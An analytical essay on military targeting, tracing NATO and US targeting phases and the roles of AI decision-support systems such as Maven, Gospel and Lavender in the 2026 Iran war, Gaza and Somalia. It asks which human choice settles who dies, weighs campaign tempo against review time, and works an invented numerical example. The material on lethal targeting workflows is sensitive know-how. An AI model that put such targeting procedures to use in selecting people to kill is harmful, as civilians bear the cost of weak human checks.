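# Who Decides Who Dies When AI Helps Choose the Targets

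## How is a strike decided, and where does AI come in?

Targeting is the process by which an armed force selects people, places and things to act against, ranks them, and chooses a weapon or other means for each. Several armed forces now use AI to sort intelligence, propose and rank targets, and help schedule attacks. On the first day of its 2026 war with Iran, the United States used one such platform, the Maven Smart System, to help strike more than 1,000 targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that this was ten times as many as was possible without the system. Israel has used other systems in Gaza.

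Both militaries insist that people still decide. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video that DefenseScoop reported in March 2026. Ben Daniel (2026) argued in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that when officers approve thousands of targets, spending seconds on each, a human signature on each strike is very little indication of who is killed or on what scale. These claims can both be true, because Cooper was speaking of the final decision, and many other decisions come before it. Soldiers call the whole sequence, from finding a target to assessing the damage, the kill chain.

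### The six phases

NATO and the United States divide targeting into six phases, which form a loop and often overlap. The main public texts are NATO's *AJP-3.9* (November 2021) and the US military's joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018). These texts describe how targeting should work, so it helps to read them alongside *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), a legal scholar's account that draws on targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

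Politicians give guidance before the first phase begins. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, where every member state has a seat, decides whether to intervene, sets the aims and approves broad "target sets" such as air defences, supply depots or the enemy's leadership. In the United States, this guidance comes from the president and the secretary of defense.

In phase 1, the commander of the joint force (all the services taking part in the operation) turns that guidance into military objectives. The commander also prioritizes targets, sets restrictions, such as limits on harm to civilians, and decides who else may validate targets. These decisions go into a targeting annex to the operation plan, which everyone uses in the later phases.

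Phase 2 is target development, which establishes what or who a possible target is, why it may be attacked and where it is. Intelligence analysts do most of it. They usually start from a system, such as a fuel industry or an air-defence network, and look for the parts whose loss would hurt the enemy most. Ekelhof notes that this study can take many months. Each candidate then gets a file with at least its identity, location, function, significance and a description. Other staff vet the file, checking that the intelligence is right and that the target serves the enemy in the way described in the file. The next step, validation, is to decide whether the target fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that govern when troops may use force. In NATO, a board chaired by the commander or a delegate makes this decision, supported by operations,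 intelligence and legal staff.

Validated targets go onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if special conditions apply to attacking them. A separate no-strike list holds what the force must not attack, such as sites protected by international law. The air, land, sea and special-operations commands can then nominate validated targets for attack. Being listed does not authorize an attack. Under NATO doctrine, calling something a "target" does not settle whether attacking it is legal, and a legal assessment must come before any engagement.

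In phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists called weaponeers work out which weapon, and how many, would produce the desired effect. Staff also estimate the collateral damage, the unintended deaths and destruction that the attack is likely to cause. A draft list of targets in order of priority then goes forward, with a recommended way of dealing with each.

The commander decides in phase 4. According to Ekelhof, officers such as the chief targeteer, the legal adviser and the director of operations brief the commander, who approves each target, rejects it, or suspends it, for example because the intelligence is too thin. Legal advisers only advise, and responsibility stays with the commander. NATO defines the approved list as "a formal order to component commands to engage targets". It asks its staffs to keep formal records of the decision-making above all in phases 2 and 4, which suggests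 that its doctrine writers thought the choices that most need recording are made in those phases, some time before anyone fires.

The component commands carry out Phase 5. The air component, for example, issues an air tasking order that assigns missions to its units. Tactical planners repeat the earlier steps in finer detail, including the legally required precautions. The force then finds the target, fixes its position, tracks it and engages it. Someone must have the authority to approve that engagement. A commander with that authority may be able to delegate it, depending on the type of target, the risk and the expected collateral damage. So one officer may put a target on the approved list and another, of a different rank, may clear the strike on the day.

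In phase 6, analysts assess what the attack achieved, track civilian casualties and recommend either striking again or taking the target off the list. Their findings inform the next round of guidance. Analysts can miss a lot, particularly in air campaigns, where finding out what a bomb did to the people nearby may require an inspection on the ground.

Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff carry out roughly 85 to 90 percent of all targeting work. If that is about right, most of the work that leads to a death is done before a commander looks at the file, and software can speed up that kind of work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a demonstration by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in which 20 people using Maven matched the targeting work of 2,000 people in 2003.

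### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

The full process applies to deliberate targeting, in which a force plans strikes in advance from a list of targets. Some targets are scheduled for a set time. Others are "on call", meaning the plan is ready and the force waits for the target to appear. Dynamic targeting is for targets that turn up during operations, normally within the current 24 hours. These may already be on a list but not selected for that round, or they may be unexpected.

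*JP 3-60* requires the same general standards of intelligence for deliberate and dynamic targets, but says the file on a dynamic target may be less detailed. A dynamic target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it. People can therefore identify, validate and approve a target within a single shift, which leaves them far less time to catch one another's mistakes.

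The two modes mix in practice. The US manual describes a strike in the mountains of Afghanistan in September 2003. A task force had picked its target, studied the target's habits, warned friendly civilians by radio to keep away from the area and even drafted press releases, but it did not know when it would be able to strike. One night intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village, analysts assessed the likely collateral damage, and the crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target, received clearance and fired. According to the manual, the strike killed eight enemy personnel. The task force had chosen the target well before the attack, but analysts judged who else was nearby on the night itself.

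A force can also shift from one mode to the other. Ekelhof warns that if an alliance enters a war with few prepared targets, it may use them up within days or weeks and then spend its time reacting to events. Close combat and self-defence are not part of this process.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Public debate about AI in war long centred on autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, defines these as weapons that, once switched on, can find, choose and attack targets without further human action. They need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. A decision-support system is software that gives information to a person, who makes the decision. It may describe a situation, predict what the enemy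 will do, or recommend an action, for instance by nominating a target.

Autonomous weapons operate in the execution phase, while decision support can be used at almost any stage, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage. Blanchard and Bruun think, however, that its use in setting the overall goals of a campaign is still more aspiration than fact. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter (a false positive) attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

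How much protection that person provides depends on how carefully he or she checks the machine's recommendation. People tend to accept such recommendations with too little checking, a habit known as automation bias, and Blanchard and Bruun describe how a user can become a passive approver. The American Patriot missile system can fall into either category, depending on its setting and the orders behind it. It has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator.

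The two kinds of system also work in a similar way, and for the question of who decides, this similarity matters more than their differences. Both can match data against a target profile, a general description of what counts as a target. In an autonomous weapon, the profile consists of technical indicators its sensors can detect. A decision-support system may compare one person's recorded habits, such as movements and contacts, with those of people already under suspicion, and flag the person if the patterns correlate. In both cases, somebody decided in advance and in general terms what a target looks like, perhaps while designing the software, and a machine then applied that description to an individual the designer had never heard of. This is why Ekelhof wanted the debate to move from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting. The selection of targets runs through several phases and need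 not involve a weapon.

### Maven, Gospel and Lavender

Three decision-support systems come up most often, and what is known about them varies in quality.

Maven, made by the US company Palantir, merges data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting, according to official accounts. Pentagon officials told a conference that it has over 100,000 users and helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, has summarised reports that the Pentagon's AI systems there also recommended hundreds of targets, ranked them and even evaluated whether attacking them was legal. These reports are less well supported than the official claims.

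Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, is an Israeli system that deals mainly with places. Israel's military, the IDF (2024), says in a statement last updated in October 2026 that the system combines large datasets and suggests physical objects for an analyst to examine for links to an armed group. The Jerusalem Post, relaying a Washington Post investigation, described it as an umbrella system that takes in estimates from several other algorithms and that analysts can query. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an outside commentary in Opinio Juris, infers that Gospel connects people of interest with locations, which in Gaza are very probably their family homes.

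Lavender deals with people and became widely known through an investigation by Abraham (2024). *‘Lavender’* described an AI system that marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. The Washington Post's sources, as cited by The Jerusalem Post, said it scored each person's likelihood of belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones could raise the score. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* repeats a reported misidentification rate of 10 percent. The IDF disputes this account, calling Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. In a 2024 statement quoted by Fortune (2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one.

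On paper, the Israeli chain resembles NATO's. The IDF requires an analyst to identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer to approve the identification and an operational commander to decide on the strike, with a separate assessment of expected civilian harm each time. It maintains that neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for a target. The journalists' sources allege that the people reviewing the software's output checked very little. Parts of both accounts could be true, since the IDF's statement is mostly about rules and the sources were describing practice. But the accounts directly contradict each other on whether Lavender scores people at all, and the evidence against the IDF's version comes from unnamed officers whose accounts Fortune could not verify.

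### Four places to look

If one human choice along this chain settles who is killed, there are four obvious places to look for it. The first is the design of the campaign, where political leaders and the senior commander set the aims, the kinds of target and the restraints. The second is target development, including the settings of any software used there, because that is where a particular person or building is added to a list. The third is approval, which Cooper and the IDF point to because a commander who has seen the file can still refuse. The fourth is engagement, because the crew that releases the weapon does the killing, even though it may know far less about the target than the analysts who compiled the file.

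## What makes a decision the one that settles who dies?

A man who dies in an airstrike would still be alive if the army had not planned the campaign, if analysts had left him off the target list, if an officer had refused to approve the strike, or if the crew had not fired. His death depended on all of these choices, so we can't single one out just by showing that he would have lived without it. Philosophers call this the problem of causal selection. *Causal selection in context* (2025), a paper in the philosophy of science, uses the familiar example of a forest fire started by a dropped cigarette. The fire needed oxygen just as much, but people cite the cigarette to explain it. John Stuart Mill thought this preference had no scientific basis. Philosophers now mostly agree that the choice of cause depends on what one wants to explain, but they disagree about whether that makes the choice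 arbitrary.

Someone who asks which choice settled a death in war may want to know any of five things:

- Contrast: does the choice explain why this person died and not another?
- Control: could the person who made the choice have prevented the death?
- Knowledge: did that person know who would die?
- Intention: was that person trying to bring the death about?
- Authority: did that person have the right to decide?

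The contrast test draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton's work on explanation. *Making a Difference* argued that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and that a good answer names a cause that was present in one case and had no counterpart in the other. A runner's steroid use explains why he beat a rival who took none, but not why he beat a rival who took them too. Similarly, a flag from targeting software may explain why a man died and his unflagged neighbour did not, but not why he died and another flagged man lived. So a choice can pass the test for one comparison and fail it for another.

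Control usually means that a person could have done otherwise. In a chain of decisions, that is not always enough to determine who dies, because an officer may be free to refuse a strike and still be unable to save anyone if the file then goes to a colleague who will sign it. A lack of control also doesn't always clear a person of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes Harry Frankfurt's case of Jones, who does something for his own reasons while another man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Black never has to step in, and Jones seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Critics doubt that the example removes all of Jones's alternatives.

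Software can also reduce control without removing it. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw risky tasks with help from an AI system that let them choose from all six possible actions or from only four, two or one of them. The study's premise is that blocking unsafe options may prevent harm but may also undermine the overseer's moral responsibility, which was a reason for having an overseer.

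The knowledge test matters because people can cause harm they had no reason to expect, as in the encyclopedia's example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. People involved in targeting usually know more than that. An officer may know the target's name, a crew may know only the coordinates, and the person who configured the software may know that it will pick out thousands of people without knowing who any of them are. An officer may also know who will die but be wrong in thinking that person is a fighter.

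The philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that we resent an injury far more when it comes from malice or "contemptuous disregard" than when it is an accident. An officer who approves a strike normally intends to kill the target but not bystanders, even when the officer expects some to die. Intention is therefore a much clearer test for targets than for bystanders, for whom the question is more often whether the officer disregarded their lives.

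Authority comes partly from rank and written orders. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) uses the term "normative authority" to mean "the right and power to make morally and legally salient choices". The person with the right to decide isn't always the one who uses the power. An analyst who leaves a doubt out of a file has some power over the result without any right to decide it. A commander has that right, but uses little of the power when signing whatever arrives.

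### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic also proposes that, at a minimum, human judgment in the kill chain must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of what happened. She uses "explanation" in the everyday sense of what we would mention first if someone asked why events turned out as they did. Human judgment does not meet this standard just because the strike would not have happened without a human action.

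Davidovic applies this standard to agents built on large language models, which can plan their own steps and use other tools. She focuses on their use in data fusion, which combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and other reports into a single picture. Such an agent might judge that a radar return at 45 mph and a camera track at 38 mph come from the same vehicle. It might also choose which sensors to trust and when to consult a human. Davidovic argues that data fusion and intelligence analysis often explain why one target was hit and not another. If an agent does this work, she concludes, human judgment is missing from the part of the process that best explains the result.

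*Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Opinio Juris, 2026) questions whether having a human authorise each attack is a sufficient safeguard, though many people find it reassuring that a human still decides last. When the AI company Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons, its position seemed to imply that this authorisation was the central safeguard, according to the article.

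Davidovic replies with a story about a prosecutor. It is meant to show that, as Davidovic writes in a summary of the paper, "the button-press is not where the decision was made." A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was seen nearby and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but does not mention that video supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. To explain the mistake, we would point to what the officer left out rather than to the prosecutor.

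In the story, though, the prosecutor had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. If she had charged fifty people that morning without asking whether any of them had an alibi, we would mention that too. So the reply is strongest where the file was misleading and the approver had no real chance to find out. It is weaker where the approver could have checked and did not, or where the file was accurate and the approver had to judge whether to attack.

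When people explain an outcome, they may also focus on the end of the chain more than Davidovic expects. Miller's survey of the psychology, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), covers experiments in which people imagined how a bad outcome could have been avoided. They tended to change recent events more readily than distant ones, and deliberate acts more readily than accidents. One experiment used a story about a man who came home late and found his wife unconscious, after which she died. Participants overwhelmingly picked out his decision to stop at a bar over three delays he had not chosen, wherever it came in the sequence. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants judged the later of two agents more harshly overall. An approval is both recent and deliberate, so many people would probably mention it early. But these experiments are about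 how people assign causes and blame, so they do not settle whether people are right to do so, and most did not address Davidovic's narrower question of why one target was hit and not another.

Her argument is also specific to language-model agents used for data fusion, and she says it is unclear how far militaries have got in using them. With older tools, she says, a human decides in advance what the system should flag, trust or discard, so human judgment can still explain who died. She also says that the high-level intentions behind an operation, along with the data, are a main factor in which targets are struck.

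### An invented example

Simple arithmetic shows how much the steps can differ. Suppose an army is fighting an armed group in a territory with 1,000,000 adults. Its software flags 25,000 of them as likely members. Analysts rank 2,500 of these for attack, and planners schedule strikes on 250. An officer approves 240 strikes and refuses ten. Crews carry out 235 and call off five. Here we assume each strike kills its target, and leave bystanders aside for now.

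One way to measure each step is to divide the number of people before it by the number after it and take the logarithm to base 2. The result is in bits, and one bit means the group has halved. The digital-rights group EFF uses the same arithmetic to show how facts identify people online. For example, knowing someone's star sign narrows the group to about one person in twelve, which is worth 3.58 bits. Bits are useful because they can be added up across the steps.

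| Step | People left | Share kept | Narrowing in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags | 25,000 | 1 in 40 | 5.3 |
| Analysts rank for attack | 2,500 | 1 in 10 | 3.3 |
| Planners schedule | 250 | 1 in 10 | 3.3 |
| Officer approves | 240 | 24 in 25 | 0.06 |
| Crews strike | 235 | 47 in 48 | 0.03 |

The whole chain narrows the population by about 12.1 bits, and approval and firing together contribute less than 1 percent of that. But the officer could have refused all 250 strikes, and the crews together could have called off all 240 that reached them.

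### Why the tests disagree

If we compare one of the 235 dead men with a survivor picked at random, there is a 97.5 percent chance that the survivor dropped out when the software flagged other people, and only about a 1 in 100,000 chance that the officer's refusal saved him. In most comparisons, then, the flag explains why one man died and the other did not. But if the survivor is one of the ten whose strikes the officer refused, the officer's approval explains the difference, because the software flagged both men.

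The control test instead compares the man's death with his own survival. Lipton thought that questions about two people are often a roundabout way of making this comparison for one of them. Here the officer matters a great deal, because a refusal would have kept the man alive. On paper the officer also knows who the target is, intends his death and has the authority to approve it. The person who configured the software may lack that knowledge, intention and authority, even though their choices explain most of the contrasts. How well a real officer meets these conditions depends on how much time and information they have. It is also harder to say who killed the man when the knowledge, the intention and the physical act belong to different people. Theories of divided agency address this problem.

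A radio illustrates the split between contrast and control more simply. In *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, Calcott discusses a radio with a dial for selecting the station and a switch for turning the sound on or off. Target development is more like the dial, and approval is more like the switch. The comparison is imperfect because an officer who considers each strike separately has 250 switches and can use them to choose among people, though in the example the officer leaves almost all of them on.

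The 0.06 bits therefore describes how the officer used the power to refuse, not how large that power was. An officer who approved 25 of the 250 strikes would have narrowed the group by 3.3 bits, as much as the planners did. In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015) make the related point that a more general measure of how finely a cause controls its effect is not well defined until one says how likely each state of the cause is. Two officers with the same power to refuse may therefore have very different scores if one refuses much more often.

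The scores also depend on the order of the steps. EFF notes that someone's star sign adds nothing if you already know their birthday. Similarly, if analysts have already removed everyone the officer would have refused, the officer's step scores zero, however carefully he or she reads the files. The starting population matters too. Counting from 2,000,000 people, including children, would raise the software's score from 5.3 to 6.3 bits, even if everyone did exactly the same things.

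The strongest reason not to treat narrowing as a measure of moral weight is that it counts the people each step leaves out. If the army lowered the software's threshold for flagging people so that it flagged 50,000, the step would narrow the population by 4.3 bits instead of 5.3, so the more reckless setting would get the lower score. An officer who approved every strike without opening a file would score zero, while one who studied the files and refused most of them would score several bits. A lottery that chose 250 names from the 2,500 would score the same as the planners, even though nobody would have judged whom to attack.

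The measure does not apply to bystanders. A child who dies in the house next door was never on the list, so none of the five steps selected her. The hour of the strike, the size of the bomb, or how many civilian deaths the army was prepared to accept may explain why she died and another child survived.

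## What do the campaign plan and its demand for targets settle?

Before anyone puts a particular person or building on a list, the leaders who design a campaign set its aims, the kinds of target and the restraints. They also have a rough idea of how many strikes they want each day, and they decide how many people will check the targets.

The 2026 war with Iran shows how much these early decisions cover. On its third day, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, gave a briefing with General Dan Caine, the country's most senior officer (Department of War, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). Hegseth said the aims were to destroy Iran's offensive missiles, its missile production, its navy "and other security infrastructure", and to keep it from getting nuclear weapons. Most of these aims are also classes of target. By April, US forces had struck more than 2,000 command-and-control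 targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, according to a White House count cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). An Iranian radar technician was therefore in much more danger than a dentist in the same town, even before any analyst had looked at the technician's radar.

"Other security infrastructure" could cover a lot. Outsiders can't check whether the written orders were narrower, because the Pentagon has classified the campaign's operational goals. Nieberg and Slayton (2026) reported the classification in *The Pentagon classified the mission statement for Operation Epic Fury*, based on an inspector general's findings.

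Hegseth also promised "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement", without saying which rules he meant. Rules of engagement normally apply to a whole operation, and RUSI notes that they are often looser for dynamic strikes. Caine quoted the president's order to begin as "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." The order probably referred to the operation as a whole and did not forbid crews to call off individual strikes, but an officer with doubts about a target that night would still have known what the president wanted.

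### The pace in Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, by Caine's count, but did not keep up that pace. *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (Phillips, 2026) gives the military's count after three days. The later totals come from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), the follow-up covering the first 29 days, and the fact sheet of 6 April.

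| Day of the war | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | over 1,700 | 350 |
| 13 | about 6,000 | 430 |
| 29 | over 11,000 | 310 |
| 38 | over 13,000 | 220 |

The totals are rounded and leave out Israel's strikes. A "target" could be one missile launcher or a whole headquarters, so the totals don't measure how many people died.

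The first day was exceptional partly because planners had prepared for it. Caine called it the result of months, and in some cases years, of planning against "this particular target set". The first thousand strikes are therefore better evidence of how fast the United States could hit targets it already had than of how fast Maven could find new ones. Finding new targets matters more as a war goes on. Klare writes that Maven can review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes.

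### When the list runs short

In earlier wars, Israel's air force ran out of targets after a few weeks because it had hit everything it knew about, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*. The military set up a targeting directorate to build a "bank" of targets before the next war. After October 2023, the bank ran low. Two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post, in an investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, that the military used Gospel to refill it so that the bombing could continue without a break.

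Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day. That would be a 730-fold increase, but the figure of 50 can't include every target Israel attacked. Metagora's *File* (2023), a blog post, reproduces figures from +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* that put the number of targets Israel struck in the 2014 war alone at between 5,266 and 6,231. At 50 a year, analysts would have needed more than a century to find that many. Kohavi may have been counting only targets that analysts developed fully in peacetime.

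Even finding 100 targets a day was too slow for the pace of the bombing. By the same figures, Israel struck between 103 and 187 targets a day in its four earlier Gaza campaigns, and 429 a day in the first 35 days of the 2023 war. If a force strikes 429 targets a day and finds 100, a bank of 10,000 targets shrinks by 329 a day and is empty in about a month. The commander must then slow down, find targets faster or accept weaker ones.

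There are signs that all three happened in Gaza. The IDF's *Operational Targets* (2024) counts about 32,000 targets struck from the air by 2 April 2024. Subtracting the first 15,000 leaves roughly 120 a day for the remaining months, close to Kohavi's rate. The match may be a coincidence, since the two counts may not cover the same strikes, and a truce and foreign pressure also slowed the bombing. Israeli military intelligence said it had tripled its target bank since the start of the war, according to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*. The Post's sources said that at the start of the war the military cut the human intelligence it required to back up a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one.

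Some of the pressure reportedly came from Prime Minister Netanyahu. Anzalone, in *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence*, relays Israeli journalist Nahum Barnea's report that, at a meeting on 9 October 2023, the chief of staff said his forces were hitting 1,500 targets a day and Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000?" Told that the military lacked the intelligence for that, Netanyahu reportedly replied that he was not interested in targets and wanted houses taken down. Barnea's sources are unnamed. The figure of 1,500 is far above the 35-day average, so it may reflect a brief peak or a different way of counting.

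Demand for targets can also lead people to add them without an order. Anzalone quotes a +972 source who one day added about 1,200 targets to a tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. The source had got used to a certain pace and treated a quieter day as a shortage.

Opinio Juris points out that Israel's military does not appear to deny producing targets on a large scale. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say that the software's part is only "very preliminary" and that more senior intelligence officers and legal advisers then examine its recommendations. How much protection this review gives depends partly on how much time the reviewers have.

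### How much time each target gets

The average time available to review a target is the number of reviewers on duty, times the hours they work, divided by the number of targets:

time per target = reviewers × hours ÷ targets

Suppose 20 reviewers are on duty round the clock, which would take about 60 people working eight-hour shifts. They have 480 hours, or 28,800 minutes, of review time each day. If they must review 1,000 targets a day, each target gets 28.8 minutes. If headquarters wants 3,000, each gets 9.6 minutes, unless it triples the staff too. If two people have to read every file, these times fall to 14.4 and 4.8 minutes. Reviewers also spend time on targets they reject, so the time per target depends on how many files they see, which may be much larger than the number of strikes.

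Some militaries have planned for very little time per decision. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 report on Maven's development, compares the XVIII Airborne Corps' roughly 20 people with the 2,000 or more in the Iraq war cell. It also says army leaders hoped for 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, which would give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time with 20 people, or two hours with 2,000. The comparison came from exercises with practice targets and measured efficiency, not how often people chose the wrong target. Since then, the Pentagon has used Maven in a large war and decided to make it a permanent, formally funded program, a decision covered in CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

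NATO had the opposite problem in Libya in 2011, when it struggled to deal with 20 to 30 targets a day, according to *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (Hart, 2025). Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal, wants to raise capacity more than tenfold without adding staff, which would cut the human time per target to less than a tenth of what it is now. He expects software to do much of the work and accepts that no human would be directly involved in the decision for some targets. Hart now advises Oracle, which sells the kind of cloud computing he recommends.

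Spending less time on each target doesn't necessarily make decisions worse if the software gives reviewers better files. A former Israeli military leader told the Post that image recognition had cut the work of finding a buried rocket launcher or a tunnel from a week to 30 minutes. But someone still has to check whether the software was right.

The formula also assumes that people review targets at the same rate as crews strike them, which was not the case on the first day in Iran. If 20 reviewers had spent six months on 1,000 targets, they could have given each one more than 80 hours, although a file finished months before the strike may be out of date.

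The formula doesn't fully explain how quickly targets could be vetted in Gaza. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre round the clock early in the war. If each worked eight hours a day, they had 2,400 hours between them, or about five and a half hours for each of 429 targets. Yet its sources said vetting a target could take as little as three minutes. They may have had less time than the average suggests, because many of the soldiers must have had other work, the software may have proposed far more targets than Israel struck, and targets may have come in bursts. The historian Adam Raz calculated that Israel hit about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. But a shortage of staff doesn't by itself account for three-minute checks, and some officers may have decided that three minutes was enough.

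### Maven in Somalia

Somalia is one place to look for evidence on whether faster targeting leads to more civilian deaths. The monitoring group Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007, and Maven's image-recognition software arrived at a base in the country in December 2017. In November 2026 Airwars published Shabibi's *Maven's dawn*, which compares the two years before the software arrived with the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarised the version in The Intercept.

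| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence that the underlying risk changed, because with so few strikes, a difference of about that size would occur by chance roughly one time in four even if the risk had stayed the same.

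The study can't separate the effect of Maven from that of looser rules for strikes. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed an earlier requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes preceded Maven, so the looser rules already applied for about nine months of the "before" period. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than three times as many as the year before. Nearly all of Trump's first year had passed when Maven arrived. The count combines two countries, but it suggests that the rise began with the rule changes.

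Splitting the "before" period at March 2017 would help show whether strikes jumped then, in December, or both times. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. One exception became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim.

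Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise. Palantir told the journalists that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The data can't confirm that either, and newer data will be harder to get. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the US military has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 but stopped publishing its assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

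The uncertainty matters a great deal for judging whether AI makes war more dangerous, but it matters less for the question of who decides, because senior officials chose both to loosen the rules and to introduce Maven. The two choices may have reinforced each other, since looser rules allow more strikes and the software helps find targets.

### The case for speed

Commanders say that speed saves lives. Admiral Cooper said AI tools helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". On the fourth day of the Iran war, Caine said that Iranian missile launches had fallen by 86 percent since the first day and drone launches by 73 percent (Air Force Test Center, *Four Days In, Hegseth, Caine Say U.S. Making Decisive Progress in Iran*). Iran was firing at cities and bases across the region, so destroying launchers early may have saved lives there. Some of the drop may have come from Iran saving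 its missiles for later. Speed matters most against launchers, which can move within minutes. An extra hour spent checking a factory does little harm, because the factory will still be there tomorrow.

Blaise Misztal, of a pro-Israel security institute in Washington, told the Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. This argument is most convincing if the list of targets is fixed. If an army is going to strike the same 13,000 targets either way, striking them in five weeks instead of fifteen adds no strikes and may end the war sooner. But if software keeps adding targets, a faster pace can mean more strikes. If an army triples its pace and the harm per strike stays the same, its strikes will kill fewer civilians overall only if the war lasts less than a third as long.

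Neither war has settled the matter. Israel had been fighting in Gaza for 14 months when Misztal's remarks appeared. The Pentagon says the named operation against Iran ended on 5 May 2026, after 66 days, but LaPorta reported in *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict* that operations continued without the name. Both wars might have lasted longer at a slower pace, but nobody knows by how much.

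### The plan and the five tests

The contrast test gives the campaign plan a large role. The plan explains why the radar technician died and the dentist did not, but not why one technician died and another, at an identical radar, survived. Tempo explains other deaths. If headquarters raises the number of daily strikes from 100 to 300, people at the 250th target on the list die that day because of the increase.

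Leaders also have control because they can call off the campaign or slow it down. A fixed demand for strikes can change what an officer achieves by refusing targets. In the invented example above, planners scheduled 250 strikes from a list of 2,500 people, and the officer refused ten. If headquarters insists on 250, the planners will take the next ten names, and those people will die instead of the ten the officer saved. The person who set the number still decides how many people die, although the officer influences which people they are.

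The plan scores lowest on knowledge. The people who write it know the kinds of people it will kill and perhaps roughly how many, but apart from a few enemy leaders, they don't know who those people are. They can still know that a certain pace leaves little time for checking. A leader who triples the number of targets without adding staff cuts the review time per target from 28.8 minutes to 9.6, even if no one calculates it.

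The people who plan a campaign usually intend to destroy missiles, ships or an armed group, not to kill the people nearby. If they ask for more strikes without adding reviewers, that is one sign that they disregarded those people's lives.

The campaign plan is strongest on authority, because the president or prime minister and the senior commander have the clearest right to set a campaign's aims and pace. In practice, people much lower down can make choices on the same scale. The source who added 1,200 targets on a quiet day later called that a serious decision and said such decisions "were not made at high levels".

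## What is decided when a target is put on the list?

Planners and commanders rarely see a target themselves. Most of what they know about it comes from a database record that someone else wrote, sometimes many years earlier. Target development produces that record, which includes the target's identity, its location and the reason for attacking it.

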